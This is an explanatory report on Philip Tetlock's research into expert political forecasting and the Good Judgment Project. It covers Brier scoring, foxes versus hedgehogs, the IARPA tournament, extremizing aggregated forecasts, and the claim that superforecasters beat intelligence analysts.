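# Philip Tetlock, the Good Judgment Project and the origins of superforecasting

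## What did Tetlock find when he scored experts' predictions?

Philip Tetlock is a political psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who studies how well people predict political and economic events. In the 1980s, while at Berkeley, he began asking experts to put numbers on their predictions, and he reported the results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. He and the psychologist Barbara Mellers later led the Good Judgment Project, a university team that won a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies and called its best volunteers "superforecasters". The project makes most sense as a response to his earlier work, which left many readers thinking that political experts predict about as well as a chimpanzee throwing darts.

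The work started with the Cold War. Liberal advisers were sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous, and conservative ones were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet Union eventually collapsed, and both camps explained away their mistakes. In the talk *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock (2007) called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", in which nobody has to change their mind whatever happens.

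Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "this might happen" can mean a probability of 10% or of 90%. Forecasters who use such vague language can always choose the meaning that suits them afterwards. Tetlock therefore asked for numerical probabilities in advance and scored them against what happened.

### How to score a probability

The usual tool is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. It is calculated by squaring the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not) for each possible outcome, then adding up the squares. If someone gives an event a 90% chance, and so a 10% chance of not happening, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens and (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not. A perfect forecast gets 0, the worst possible gets 2, and someone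 who says 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.5 each time. Many later papers count only one of the two squares, which halves every figure and gives a scale from 0 to 1.

Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If an event has probability p and the forecaster states f, the expected score is 2[p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²], which is smallest when f equals p. Rounding up to sound bold or down to stay safe worsens the score on average.

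A Brier score combines two skills, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will occur. Resolution is how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not, by giving them different probabilities. It is easy to have calibration without resolution. Suppose 30 events out of 100 occur. That 30% is the base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A forecaster who says 30% every time has perfect calibration, no resolution, and a Brier score of 0.42. Another says 60% for forty of the events, of which 24 occur, and 10% for the other sixty, of which 6 occur. Her calibration is also perfect, so her better score of 0.30 is due entirely to resolution.

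Each expert in Tetlock's first study answered alone. The study used neither of two methods, important later in this report, for combining many people's forecasts into one probability. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly and a formula combines them. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as a probability. For example, a contract that pays $1 and sells for 70 cents implies a chance of about 70%.

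### The experts and what they had to beat

Tetlock signed up 284 experts whose work involved commentary or advice on politics and the economy, as Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. Among them were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. Typically they had a doctorate, and on average they had twelve years of experience. Over about two decades he asked them about places and subjects inside and outside their own fields. Would apartheid end without violence? Would Gorbachev fall to a coup? Would Canada break up? (Many thought it would, according to the *New Yorker* review that *The Limits of Expertise* quotes.)

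Most questions offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives the example of economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. This format probably explains why accounts of the study differ on the number of predictions. The journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock, in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), count some 28,000 predictions, while Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts. A question with three outcomes produces three probabilities, and 82,361 divided by three is about 27,450, so the larger number is almost certainly a count of probabilities and the smaller one a count of questions.

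Tetlock compared the experts' accuracy with several benchmarks. The most famous is the "dart-throwing chimp", a strategy that gives every outcome the same probability, such as one third each when there are three. The average expert beat it only slightly.

Overconfidence is a large part of why experts with a doctorate and twelve years in the field scored so close to a strategy of giving every outcome equal odds. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, Tetlock said that analysts who called themselves 80 or 90% sure were often right only 60 or 70% of the time. An illustrative calculation, not from the study, shows how this hurts their scores, where lower is better. Equal odds on three outcomes always scores 0.67. An expert who puts 80% on one outcome and 10% on each of the others, and who picks the right one 60% of the time, averages 0.62. If she puts 90% on her favourite and is still right 60%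 of the time, she averages about 0.70, which is worse than equal odds even though she picks the right outcome nearly twice as often as chance would. If she had put 60% on her favourite and 20% on each of the others, she would have averaged 0.56.

Gardner and Tetlock report that the average expert did slightly worse than simple extrapolation rules, which predict more of the same. In a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte notes that the experts gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo. Formal statistical models, which estimate how a quantity depends on its own past values and on those of other variables, did better than both the extrapolation rules and every group of humans.

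Tetlock also scored Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for people without special knowledge. They did far worse than the experts and worse than the dart-throwing chimp. But experts forecasting outside their own field, whom Tetlock called dilettantes, did about as well as the specialists. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock recalled a lunch companion telling him in the late 1980s that the average political expert would be hard-pressed to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. The comparison with dilettantes largely supports this. General knowledge of politics seems to help a good deal, and further specialisation seems to add very little.

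### Foxes and hedgehogs

Some experts did consistently better than others. According to LeCompte, those who did well on short-range questions also did well on long-range ones and on subjects outside their field, which is hard to explain by luck. Tetlock looked for what these experts had in common and found that their style of thinking predicted accuracy, while political ideology, qualifications and access to classified information did not.

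Tetlock borrowed the labels "hedgehog" and "fox" from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who took them from a line of ancient Greek verse. Hedgehogs explain most things by one big idea and confidently extend it into new areas. Foxes draw on many ideas, distrust grand theories and often say "however". Tetlock placed the experts along a continuum between the two. Compared with hedgehogs, foxes had a low need for closure, the psychologists' term for wanting a settled answer and disliking ambiguity.

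Gardner and Tetlock report that the hedgehogs lost rather soundly to the chimp, while the foxes beat it and sometimes beat extrapolation too, though not by a wide margin. The foxes still lost to the statistical models. Collins reports that the foxes did better than the hedgehogs on resolution as well as calibration. They were therefore better at telling which events would happen, and didn't win merely by giving cautious probabilities, which avoid terrible scores.

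Expertise made the hedgehogs worse at forecasting. Their weakest forecasts were long-range ones inside their own specialism, where they did worse than the dilettantes. LeCompte's summary offers two explanations: a rigid worldview produces larger errors the further ahead one projects it, and people with such a worldview become less flexible as they learn more. Tetlock's measurements of how experts changed their beliefs fit the second explanation. He compared their shifts with those that Bayes' theorem prescribes for the same evidence. When events proved them wrong, foxes moved 59% of the prescribed distance and hedgehogs 19%. When events proved them right, hedgehogs moved 80% and foxes 60%. Experts again excused their failed predictions by saying that they had nearly come true or would come true later, but almost nobody accepted that a rival's prediction had nearly come true.

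Tetlock adjusted the scores for the difficulty of the questions, for near misses and for the hedgehogs' claim that an error had been the prudent one to make, but only implausibly large adjustments closed the gap with the foxes. Still, two of his findings complicate the simple advice to trust foxes. First, the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes', so the hedgehogs must have been wrong in opposite directions, and their errors largely cancelled. Second, foxes found too many scenarios plausible. When Tetlock split the question of Canada's break-up into detailed scenarios and asked for the probability of each, the experts' answers added up to 1.58 on average instead of 1, and the foxes' added up to 2.09. Even after the foxes had adjusted their figures to add up properly, their accuracy had fallen to the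 hedgehogs' level.

### How far ahead experts could see

Most of the questions were about events one, three or five years ahead, and accuracy fell as the time horizon grew, for specialists and dilettantes alike. Tetlock told Edge that analysts find it very hard to do appreciably better than chance beyond about one year. The 2005 book had no data on whether long-range political forecasting is impossible, though people often stretch this finding into a claim that it is. Tetlock put some longer-range questions to small groups in 1988 and 1997, and decades later he could score their forecasts.

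In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) examined forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years of two slow changes, which countries would openly become nuclear powers and which national borders would move. Specialists did better on nuclear weapons, averaging 0.034 on the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score against 0.057 for everyone else, and most of their advantage came from resolution. They even beat a benchmark that used the true frequency of change over the period, which nobody could have known at the time. On borders, specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and error grew about two and a half times faster as the time horizon lengthened than it did on nuclear weapons.

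The evidence is thin. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only fifteen of them counted as nuclear specialists. The answer scale moved in steps of ten percentage points, which is so coarse for rare events that 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues find it surprising that the study produced anything worth writing up. But it suggests that how far ahead experts can predict depends heavily on the subject, and that one year is not a general limit.

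### Are experts no better than chance?

The book became popularly known for comparing experts to dart-throwing chimpanzees, and Tetlock is partly responsible. His 2015 bestseller with Gardner, *Superforecasting*, says that "the average expert was roughly as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee" (quoted in Life Itself's *notes on tetlock and gardners superforecasting*), though it immediately adds that averages can hide differences between experts. By 2024 he and his co-authors were complaining that reviewers had exaggerated, and that the earlier book "did not show" experts to be no better than chimps. The British politician Michael Gove and the comedian John Cleese took the comparison as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock called that "a somewhat dangerous misreading".

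Tetlock's later account is closer to his data than his earlier one. The average expert did slightly better than chance, but that average combines foxes who beat chance with hedgehogs who did worse than chance.

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a more basic objection: how experts compare with chance depends on which questions they are asked. In *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he quotes the book's own appendix, which required questions to pass a "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test. Specialists would agree on the answer to a question they all found dumb, and they would probably be right. Two years later, in *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, Caplan added that the answer categories had made random guessing look better. Random guesses about economic growth would be absurd if the study had not first divided the possible answers into three sensible ranges. Caplan also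 thought that the undergraduates' very poor results deserved far more attention than Tetlock gave them, since they provide the study's one real comparison between experts and laypeople.

Caplan is right about this, so the gap between experts and chance has no single true size. A researcher can widen it by adding easy questions. Tetlock replies that such questions prove little. He and his colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody needs to be a "geopolitical genius" to see that Pakistan was likelier than Iceland to build a bomb. The objection weakens the other comparisons much less, because specialists, dilettantes, foxes, hedgehogs and statistical models all faced the same questions with the same categories. Easier questions would have raised everyone's score, and it is hard to see why they would have closed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. So the strongest finding against experts is that they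 lost to simple rules and gained little from their specialism, and the comparison with chance somewhat distracts from it.

In *Judging Judgment* (2010), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita made a different complaint, arguing that Tetlock chose people for how many facts they knew and that facts without a theory or a method are a poor basis for prediction. He was partly promoting his own game-theoretic models, but his point holds without them, and the good performance of the statistical models in Tetlock's study supports it.

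The experts also may not have tried very hard. They answered in private, probably often off the top of their heads, and Tetlock had to promise them anonymity before they would take part, so nobody could win or lose in public. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the study "was not designed to incentivize optimal performance" and that "what researchers find is often a function of how hard they look". It measured how busy professionals forecast when little depends on the answer. How well people can forecast when they are trying to win was still an open question in 2011, when the intelligence agencies' tournament began.

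## How did the Good Judgment Project win the intelligence agencies' tournament?

In June 2010 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a four-year forecasting programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), explained that many events that matter to national security leave too little data for a statistical forecast, so the agencies have to rely on human judgment. It added that earlier research had found that a mathematical combination of many independent judgments beats both individual experts and committees. Two simple ways of combining judgments, the plain average and the prediction market, had proved hard to improve on, and IARPA wanted methods that would clearly beat both.

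### The rules

IARPA chose five research teams. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes all five as university-based, but IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation* lists three contractors that were not universities. Each team recruited its own volunteers and decided how to question them and combine their answers. All five worked on the same questions, about 100 a year, including whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012 and whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011.

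Every day the teams sent their probabilities to an independent evaluator. The benchmark was the simple average of forecasts from a separate group, and IARPA wanted the teams to improve on it by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. Each question's score was the average of its daily Brier scores while it was open, typically about 102 days. Teams therefore had to be accurate early, because months of bad scores would still count against a forecast that became accurate only in the last week.

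IARPA ruled out paying people for accuracy. The Good Judgment Project (GJP) gave its volunteers $150 after the first season and $250 after the second, regardless of how well they had done, and published leader boards of the best forecasters.

The GJP won both seasons. IARPA then stopped funding the other four teams, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*, and paid for the GJP to continue for two more years, until 2015.

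### Training and teamwork

Mellers, Tetlock and their colleagues also ran experiments inside the team, randomly assigning people to different conditions. These experiments are better evidence of which methods worked than the tournament win is, because the project's volunteers, training and formulas all differed from those of its rivals.

The first season began with 2,246 volunteers. All had at least a bachelor's degree, almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. Each had taken about two hours of psychological and political tests to get in. The researchers combined three kinds of training (none, scenario training and probability training) with four ways of working to make twelve conditions. Over two seasons the volunteers made forecasts on 199 questions and could update them as often as they liked.

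Each kind of training took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to imagine more possible futures, to draw decision trees and to check that the probabilities of rival outcomes did not add up to more than 100%. Probability training taught them to find a class of similar past events and start from its base rate, to average the estimates of existing models, polls and expert panels, and to extend past trends where the quantity being forecast allowed it. It also warned them against overconfidence and against looking only for evidence that supported their views.

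Some volunteers forecast alone. Others also worked alone but could see how everyone else's forecasts were distributed. Another 653 traded in a prediction market. The rest joined online teams of up to 25 people, who shared news articles, explained their forecasts and criticised each other's reasoning.

In the first season, people who worked in teams were more accurate than people who only saw the crowd's numbers, who in turn were more accurate than people working alone. Teams could have done worse, because team members can persuade each other of the same mistake, whereas the errors of people working alone are largely independent and tend to cancel in the average. Teams also got extra instruction in how to argue constructively, so the experiment measured the combined effect of teamwork and that instruction.

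Training helped too. Mellers and colleagues found that in the first season, probability training beat scenario training, and scenario training beat no training. In the project's later analysis of all four seasons, which covered only people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions, the benefit of probability training was 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% in successive years. The two kinds of training did equally well in the first season in this sample, so the evidence that probability training beats scenario training is weaker than the evidence that training helps.

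In the fourth season, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used. Those who said they had compared the event with similar past ones were more accurate, but those who said they had applied the course's advice on political science were not. This is only suggestive, because people chose which boxes to tick, but it fits Tetlock's earlier finding that specialised political knowledge adds little to accuracy.

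### The elite teams

After the first season, the project took the five best forecasters from each of the twelve conditions and put these 60 people, its first superforecasters, into five teams of twelve. The average Brier scores in the second season, for questions open at least a month, were as follows (lower is better).

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
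| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

In a question's first week, untrained people working alone scored 0.46, hardly better than the 0.5 that comes from always answering 50%. A forecaster would get 0.46 by steadily giving 52% to the correct answer, and the superforecasters' 0.25 corresponds to about 65%. Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last.

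In ordinary teams, however, training made little difference in the second season, and in the first week the untrained teams did slightly better. Training and teamwork seem to have partly substituted for each other, perhaps because a teammate who knows about base rates can correct someone who does not.

Before the experiment, some experts told the researchers that they expected no benefit from elite teams, because some of the top scorers in any contest are lucky, and lucky people fall back towards the average the next time. If 2,246 people guessed coin tosses, the 60 best would do no better than anyone else in the next round. The superforecasters did not fall back at all, which is strong evidence that their first-season results were not mostly luck. Writing on the political science site Good Authority, Mellers and her colleague Michael Horowitz add that individual accuracy was surprisingly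 consistent across the wider group of forecasters over the two years, which supports the same conclusion without relying on the elite teams.

It is much harder to tell how much of the superforecasters' lead was skill they already had. Some luck must have gone into the first-season ranking, so even a skilled group should have slipped a little. Something probably offset that slip, but the experiment changed several things at once by giving the superforecasters excellent teammates, a flattering title and a reason to work harder. They made 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.4 for people working alone and 1.6 for ordinary teams, and answered an average of 95 questions, compared with 61 for members of ordinary teams. Frequent updating improves a score averaged over days, because an old forecast keeps counting until the forecaster replaces it.

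Updating their forecasts cannot fully explain the superforecasters' lead, since they were already far ahead in the first week. But the project had no comparison group of equally good forecasters who stayed in ordinary teams without the title of superforecaster. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged this in 2014 and proposed testing how ordinary forecasters would do if someone told them they were exceptional.

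### Turning many forecasts into one

IARPA scored a single probability per question, so the GJP had to combine its volunteers' answers. *The Good Judgment Project* (Ungar, Mellers and colleagues, 2012) describes the method used in the first season. An invented example with three forecasters shows the steps. Ann, who has an excellent record, says 80% today. Ben, whose record is average, says 50% today. Carl, also average, said 40% ten days ago and has not updated his forecast since. The plain average of their forecasts is 57%.

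The method gives some people more weight than others, so suppose Ann's forecast counts double. It also reduces a forecast's weight exponentially with age. With a time constant of two days, Carl's ten-day-old forecast keeps less than 1% of its original weight. The weighted average is now about 70%, based almost entirely on Ann's and Ben's forecasts.

Finally, the method pushes this average closer to 0 or 1, which is called extremizing. If p is the weighted average, the new forecast is

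p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

where a sets the strength of the push. When a is 1, nothing changes. When a is 2, 0.7 becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Ungar and colleagues used values between 3 and 4, and a value of 3 already turns 0.7 into 0.93.

Extremizing improved accuracy more than the other two steps did. The weights helped least in the first season, when they came from tests of intelligence, personality and knowledge. The project later weighted people by past accuracy and effort, as Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) explain in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. It also changed the averaging step. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) averaged the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probabilities, and then extremized with a single parameter estimated from data.

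Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why one should be more confident than the average of a crowd. The first reason is that the probability scale has ends. Someone who ought to say 90% can err upwards by at most 10 points but downwards by up to 90, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. The second is that each forecaster sensibly allows for his or her own ignorance, and the average keeps all of that caution even though the group knows more than any member. Suppose an event starts at even odds and five people, each with a different and independent piece of evidence, all say 60%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 1.5, so someone who had all five would put the odds at 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

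If the five people all read the same newspaper article, however, the right answer is still 60%, and extremizing makes the forecast worse. Ungar and colleagues similarly acknowledged that one could argue for no extremizing at all if everyone gives the same forecast. The right amount of extremizing depends on why the forecasters agree, but the formula uses only their numbers, which don't show the reason. A team that shares everything it finds should therefore need less extremizing than the same people working alone.

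Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, showed mathematically that with enough shared information the best forecast can be less extreme than the average. They also object to pushing forecasts away from 50%. It rains in Phoenix on roughly 10% of days, so forecasters who say 40% have seen signs of rain, and pooling their separate evidence should raise the probability above 40%. The GJP's formula, with *a* set to 2, lowers it to 31%. They would push forecasts away from the base rate instead. They tested their method on loan defaults and defective used cars, with computer models as the forecasters, so its advantage in world politics is unproven. But the Phoenix example shows a problem with any formula that treats 50% as the neutral point, especially on questions about rare events.

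The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises another objection, which is that someone has to choose how strongly to push the forecasts, and this extra freedom makes it easier to fit past questions without improving future forecasts. The project's rule beat the alternatives it tried in each of the four years, which partly answers the objection. Still, choosing a means guessing how underconfident the crowd is. Moving a forecast from 0.7 to 0.84 improves the expected Brier score only if events forecast at 0.7 happen more than about 77% of the time.

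### A question the best forecasters got wrong

In September 2011 IARPA asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. As their training recommended, the project's best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered the figure as the weeks passed without a death. In December a Chinese fisherman caught fishing illegally in South Korean waters stabbed a coast guard officer to death with a piece of broken glass.

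Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, equivalent to a steady forecast of 15%. Untrained people working alone did better, with 1.31, equivalent to a steady 19%. The teams lost because they had followed the base rate more closely, which would have earned them the better score on most such questions. Extremizing increases both the possible gain and the possible loss. With a = 2, a steady 15% becomes 3%, and the score here rises from 1.44 to 1.88. Even a well-calibrated forecaster will sometimes get results like this, so skill is visible only over many questions.

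### Polls against markets

The project's team polls were more accurate than its prediction market once the researchers weighted people by past performance, discounted old forecasts and recalibrated the result. Economists had good reason to expect the market to win, because traders who know something can profit by correcting the price. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2016) compared the two methods over two seasons and 261 events, with more than 2,400 people randomly assigned to markets or to prediction polls, where they worked alone or in teams. The market's prices were more accurate than the plain average of the polls in both seasons. The adjusted polls' lead over the market was largest at the start of long-running questions.

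The market was more accurate than the teams' unprocessed forecasts, but the teams came out ahead once the researchers applied a statistical formula to their forecasts. The comparison is a little uneven, because the researchers didn't process the market's prices in the same way. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, found that combining market prices with people's stated beliefs gave better forecasts than the prices alone, which is direct evidence that the prices missed some information. Polls look like the better choice for an organisation with a fixed crowd and a statistician to process the forecasts.

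### How large was the win?

People quote several figures for the GJP's margin of victory, often without saying what the project was compared with. Tetlock and colleagues give a margin of 60% over the simple average of forecasts from the project's own untrained volunteers working alone, and 40% over the other teams. The US government's case study *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* puts the improvement at about 70% over the benchmark group after two years, more than the other four teams' improvements combined. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's own yearly figures.

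| The GJP compared with | Margin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Official control group, first season | 60% | AI Impacts |
| Official control group, second season | 78% | AI Impacts |
| Benchmark group, after two years | about 70% | *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program* |
| Its own untrained volunteers working alone, plain average | 60% | Tetlock and colleagues |
| Other teams | 40% | Tetlock and colleagues |
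| University rivals, including Michigan and MIT | 30% to 70% | AI Impacts |

All these numbers come from the winners or from the government that paid for the tournament, but they agree reasonably well when each comparison is considered separately. In absolute terms, the forecasts were good but far from perfect. In his slides for *HFC Proposers' Day*, IARPA's Seth Goldstein (2016) put the Brier score of ACE's methods at about 0.15, equivalent to giving a 72% chance to events that happened.

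Tetlock and colleagues also estimated how much each part of the project's method contributed. Recruiting and keeping better forecasters accounted for roughly 10% of the project's advantage over the other programmes. Training added about 10% compared with no training, and working in teams or markets added about 10% compared with working alone. The algorithms added 35% compared with a plain average. These percentages can't be added together because their baselines differ. If the last three gains compounded, they would cut the error by about 47%, and the elite teams may well explain much of the difference between that and 60%.

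On these estimates, the statistics contributed more than any of the psychological methods, although the superforecasters got the attention. Rival teams had worked on similar statistics, and one showed that combined forecasts improve when researchers first correct individual judgments for over- or underconfidence. But according to the government's case study, four of the five teams struggled to recruit and retain enough volunteers. The task took about an hour a week, while many GJP forecasters spent dozens of hours. The 10% estimate for recruitment may therefore be too low, since weighting forecasts helps little when few good forecasters stay.

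## Are superforecasters better than experts?

Tetlock and Gardner's 2015 book *Superforecasting* made the project's best volunteers famous. Each year the project named its top 2% superforecasters, and many of them had jobs unrelated to world politics. One of the first the book introduces is Bill Flack, a retired US Department of Agriculture employee living in Nebraska. Tetlock and Gardner argue that such people forecast well largely because of how they think, and that others can learn to think the same way.

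Superforecasters begin by breaking a question into parts. Flack had to estimate the chance that Swiss or French scientists would find raised levels of polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. He asked what would have to be true for the test to come back positive, which is a broader question than whether Israel would have poisoned Arafat. Polonium decays quickly, so he had to consider whether scientists could still detect it years after the death. If they could, a positive test still wouldn't require Israel to be responsible, because Arafat's Palestinian enemies could have poisoned him or someone could have contaminated the body later.

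Next, superforecasters look for a base rate, then adjust it for the details of the case. To guess whether a particular family has a pet, the book recommends starting with the share of American households that have one, 62%. After making a forecast, superforecasters update it often, usually by small amounts.

### What good forecasters have in common

About 70% of superforecasters kept the title from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts. Only about 2% would have if the rankings had been pure luck, though being on elite teams also helped superforecasters stay on top. The project's paper *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that they are "partly discovered and partly created".

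Better evidence that skill lasts comes from volunteers outside the elite teams. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers, Stone and colleagues studied 743 people who took part in both of the first two seasons. Once 25 questions had closed, they picked out the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. Over the remaining 174 questions, the top 100 stayed ahead by about half a standard deviation on average. Some of that gap must come from training and teamwork, which also lasted, but it is still impressive that 25 questions were enough to tell the groups apart.

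The researchers then looked at what went along with accuracy. In this table, a higher number means a closer link with accurate forecasts.

| Characteristic | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.49 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Score on a test of pattern recognition | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 |
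| Probability training | 0.17 |
| Open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Describing oneself as a fox | 0.09 |

Frequent updating was by far the best predictor, as the book suggests. But when Mellers and colleagues scored only each person's first forecast on a question, that link disappeared, while the links with the other characteristics remained strong. So frequent updaters seem to do better because they keep their forecasts current, which takes time more than talent, rather than because their initial judgment is better. Intelligence mattered less as the tournament went on. The correlation with the pattern test fell from 0.22 for the first 50 questions to 0.10 for the last 50, perhaps because practice partly made up for lower ability.

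Being a fox hardly mattered, which is surprising given Tetlock's earlier work. But the test was weak, because volunteers placed themselves on a five-point scale and nearly all of them were already open-minded, with an average open-mindedness score of 5.9 out of 7.

### Bias, information and noise

In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tried to work out what made some forecasters better than others. They used the example of guessing whether a fair coin will land heads twice in a row, which has a base rate of 25%. A forecaster who learns the result of the first toss will say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Her forecasts vary because she has information about the outcome. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%, which is too high, so he is biased. A third sees the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it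 for the first one. He also says 0% half the time and 50% half the time, so his average is the correct 25%, but his forecasts are noisy because they vary for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

Nobody can tell from a single forecast whether it reflects information or noise. Over many questions one can, because only information makes forecasts move with the outcomes. In the model, an event happens if a hidden quantity Z*, the sum of all the evidence that bears on it, is above zero. The forecaster has an imperfect impression of that quantity, Z₀. The three components are then

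bias = E[Z₀] − E[Z*]

information = Cov(Z₀, Z*)

noise = Var(Z₀) − Cov(Z₀, Z*)

where E is the average, Var the variance and Cov the covariance, which measures how far two quantities move together.

When Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the project's data, they found that noise reduction accounted for the largest part of the benefits of training, teamwork and picking out top performers. According to slides on the study from the business school INSEAD (2023), training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, even though its designers had aimed it at bias, while teamwork and selection improved all three components. In a line quoted in the forum thread *Reduce Noise, Not Cognitive Biases*, Satopää and colleagues say that their results "place qualifications on past portrayals of top performers", including the one in *Superforecasting*. The model simplifies by treating everyone in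 a group as interchangeable and assuming that forecasters don't know about their own bias or noise. But it suggests that superforecasters differ from other people mainly in being less erratic.

This matters for comparisons with experts because averaging a crowd's forecasts also removes noise, so superforecasters should have a smaller lead as a group than as individuals. Karvetski (2021) found this in *Superforecasters*, a white paper for the company Good Judgment Inc. that compared 219 superforecasters with 14,179 users of a public forecasting site on 108 questions. Individual superforecasters' Brier scores were on average 36% lower than those of the site's users (0.166 against 0.259). When he combined each group's forecasts, the lead fell to 25% (0.146 against 0.195). The average superforecaster forecasting alone still beat the public crowd's combined forecast.

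The white paper also supports the book's account of how superforecasters update their forecasts. On average, superforecasters made almost 11 forecasts per question and changed them by 3.6 percentage points at a time, while the public made 2.8 and changed them by 5.9 points.

### The 30% claim

None of this compares superforecasters with experts. The famous comparison is the claim that superforecasters did 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret information. It first appeared in *More Chatter Than Needed*, a column about electronic surveillance by David Ignatius in The Washington Post on 1 November 2013. Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius wrote that the "top forecasters" had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to intercepts and other secrets.

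People who repeat the claim usually cite a 2015 paper by IARPA's Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market (ICPM). The ICPM opened in 2010 on the agencies' classified network, and traders bet points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that some 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it before its funding ran out in 2020.

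Goldstein and colleagues used 139 questions from the tournament's third season. The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, which was 34.7% lower than the ICPM's 0.23. Ignatius cannot have seen this result, because fewer than a fifth of the questions had closed when his column came out. He may have seen figures from the second season, but nobody has published them.

The research consultancy Arb reviewed all the studies it could find that compared forecasters with experts. Its review, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities [Gavin Leech], Yagudin and Arb, 2022), calls it a common misconception that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%. The first version said that Goldstein's team had shown superforecasters beating the intelligence community. Arb corrected this after a reader, Tim Oliver, commented that the winning forecasts came from thousands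 of ordinary volunteers as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The forecasting method gave more weight to people with good records, but the Goldstein paper contains no separate score for superforecasters. A 2017 article by Mellers, Tetlock and others cites the paper as if it did.

The two sides also combined their forecasts differently. The project beat the analysts with a prediction poll, using the weighting and extremizing that had helped it win the tournament, while the analysts had only a market, the ICPM. Goldstein's team chose the poll formula after trying many, although several others came within 2% of it. The project's own prediction market did about as well as the ICPM, and the plain average of its volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. So volunteers from the same pool lost to the analysts, tied with them or beat them by a third, depending on how the researchers combined their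 answers. AI Impacts quotes a consistent statement that the project beat the classified market by 25 or 30%, about the same margin by which the superforecasters beat the project's own market.

The fairest comparison is probably between the two markets, and a tie is still remarkable for volunteers who had no access to secrets. It suggests that classified information helped little on these questions. However, the questions needed answers that outsiders could check, and secrets may matter more on questions without such answers.

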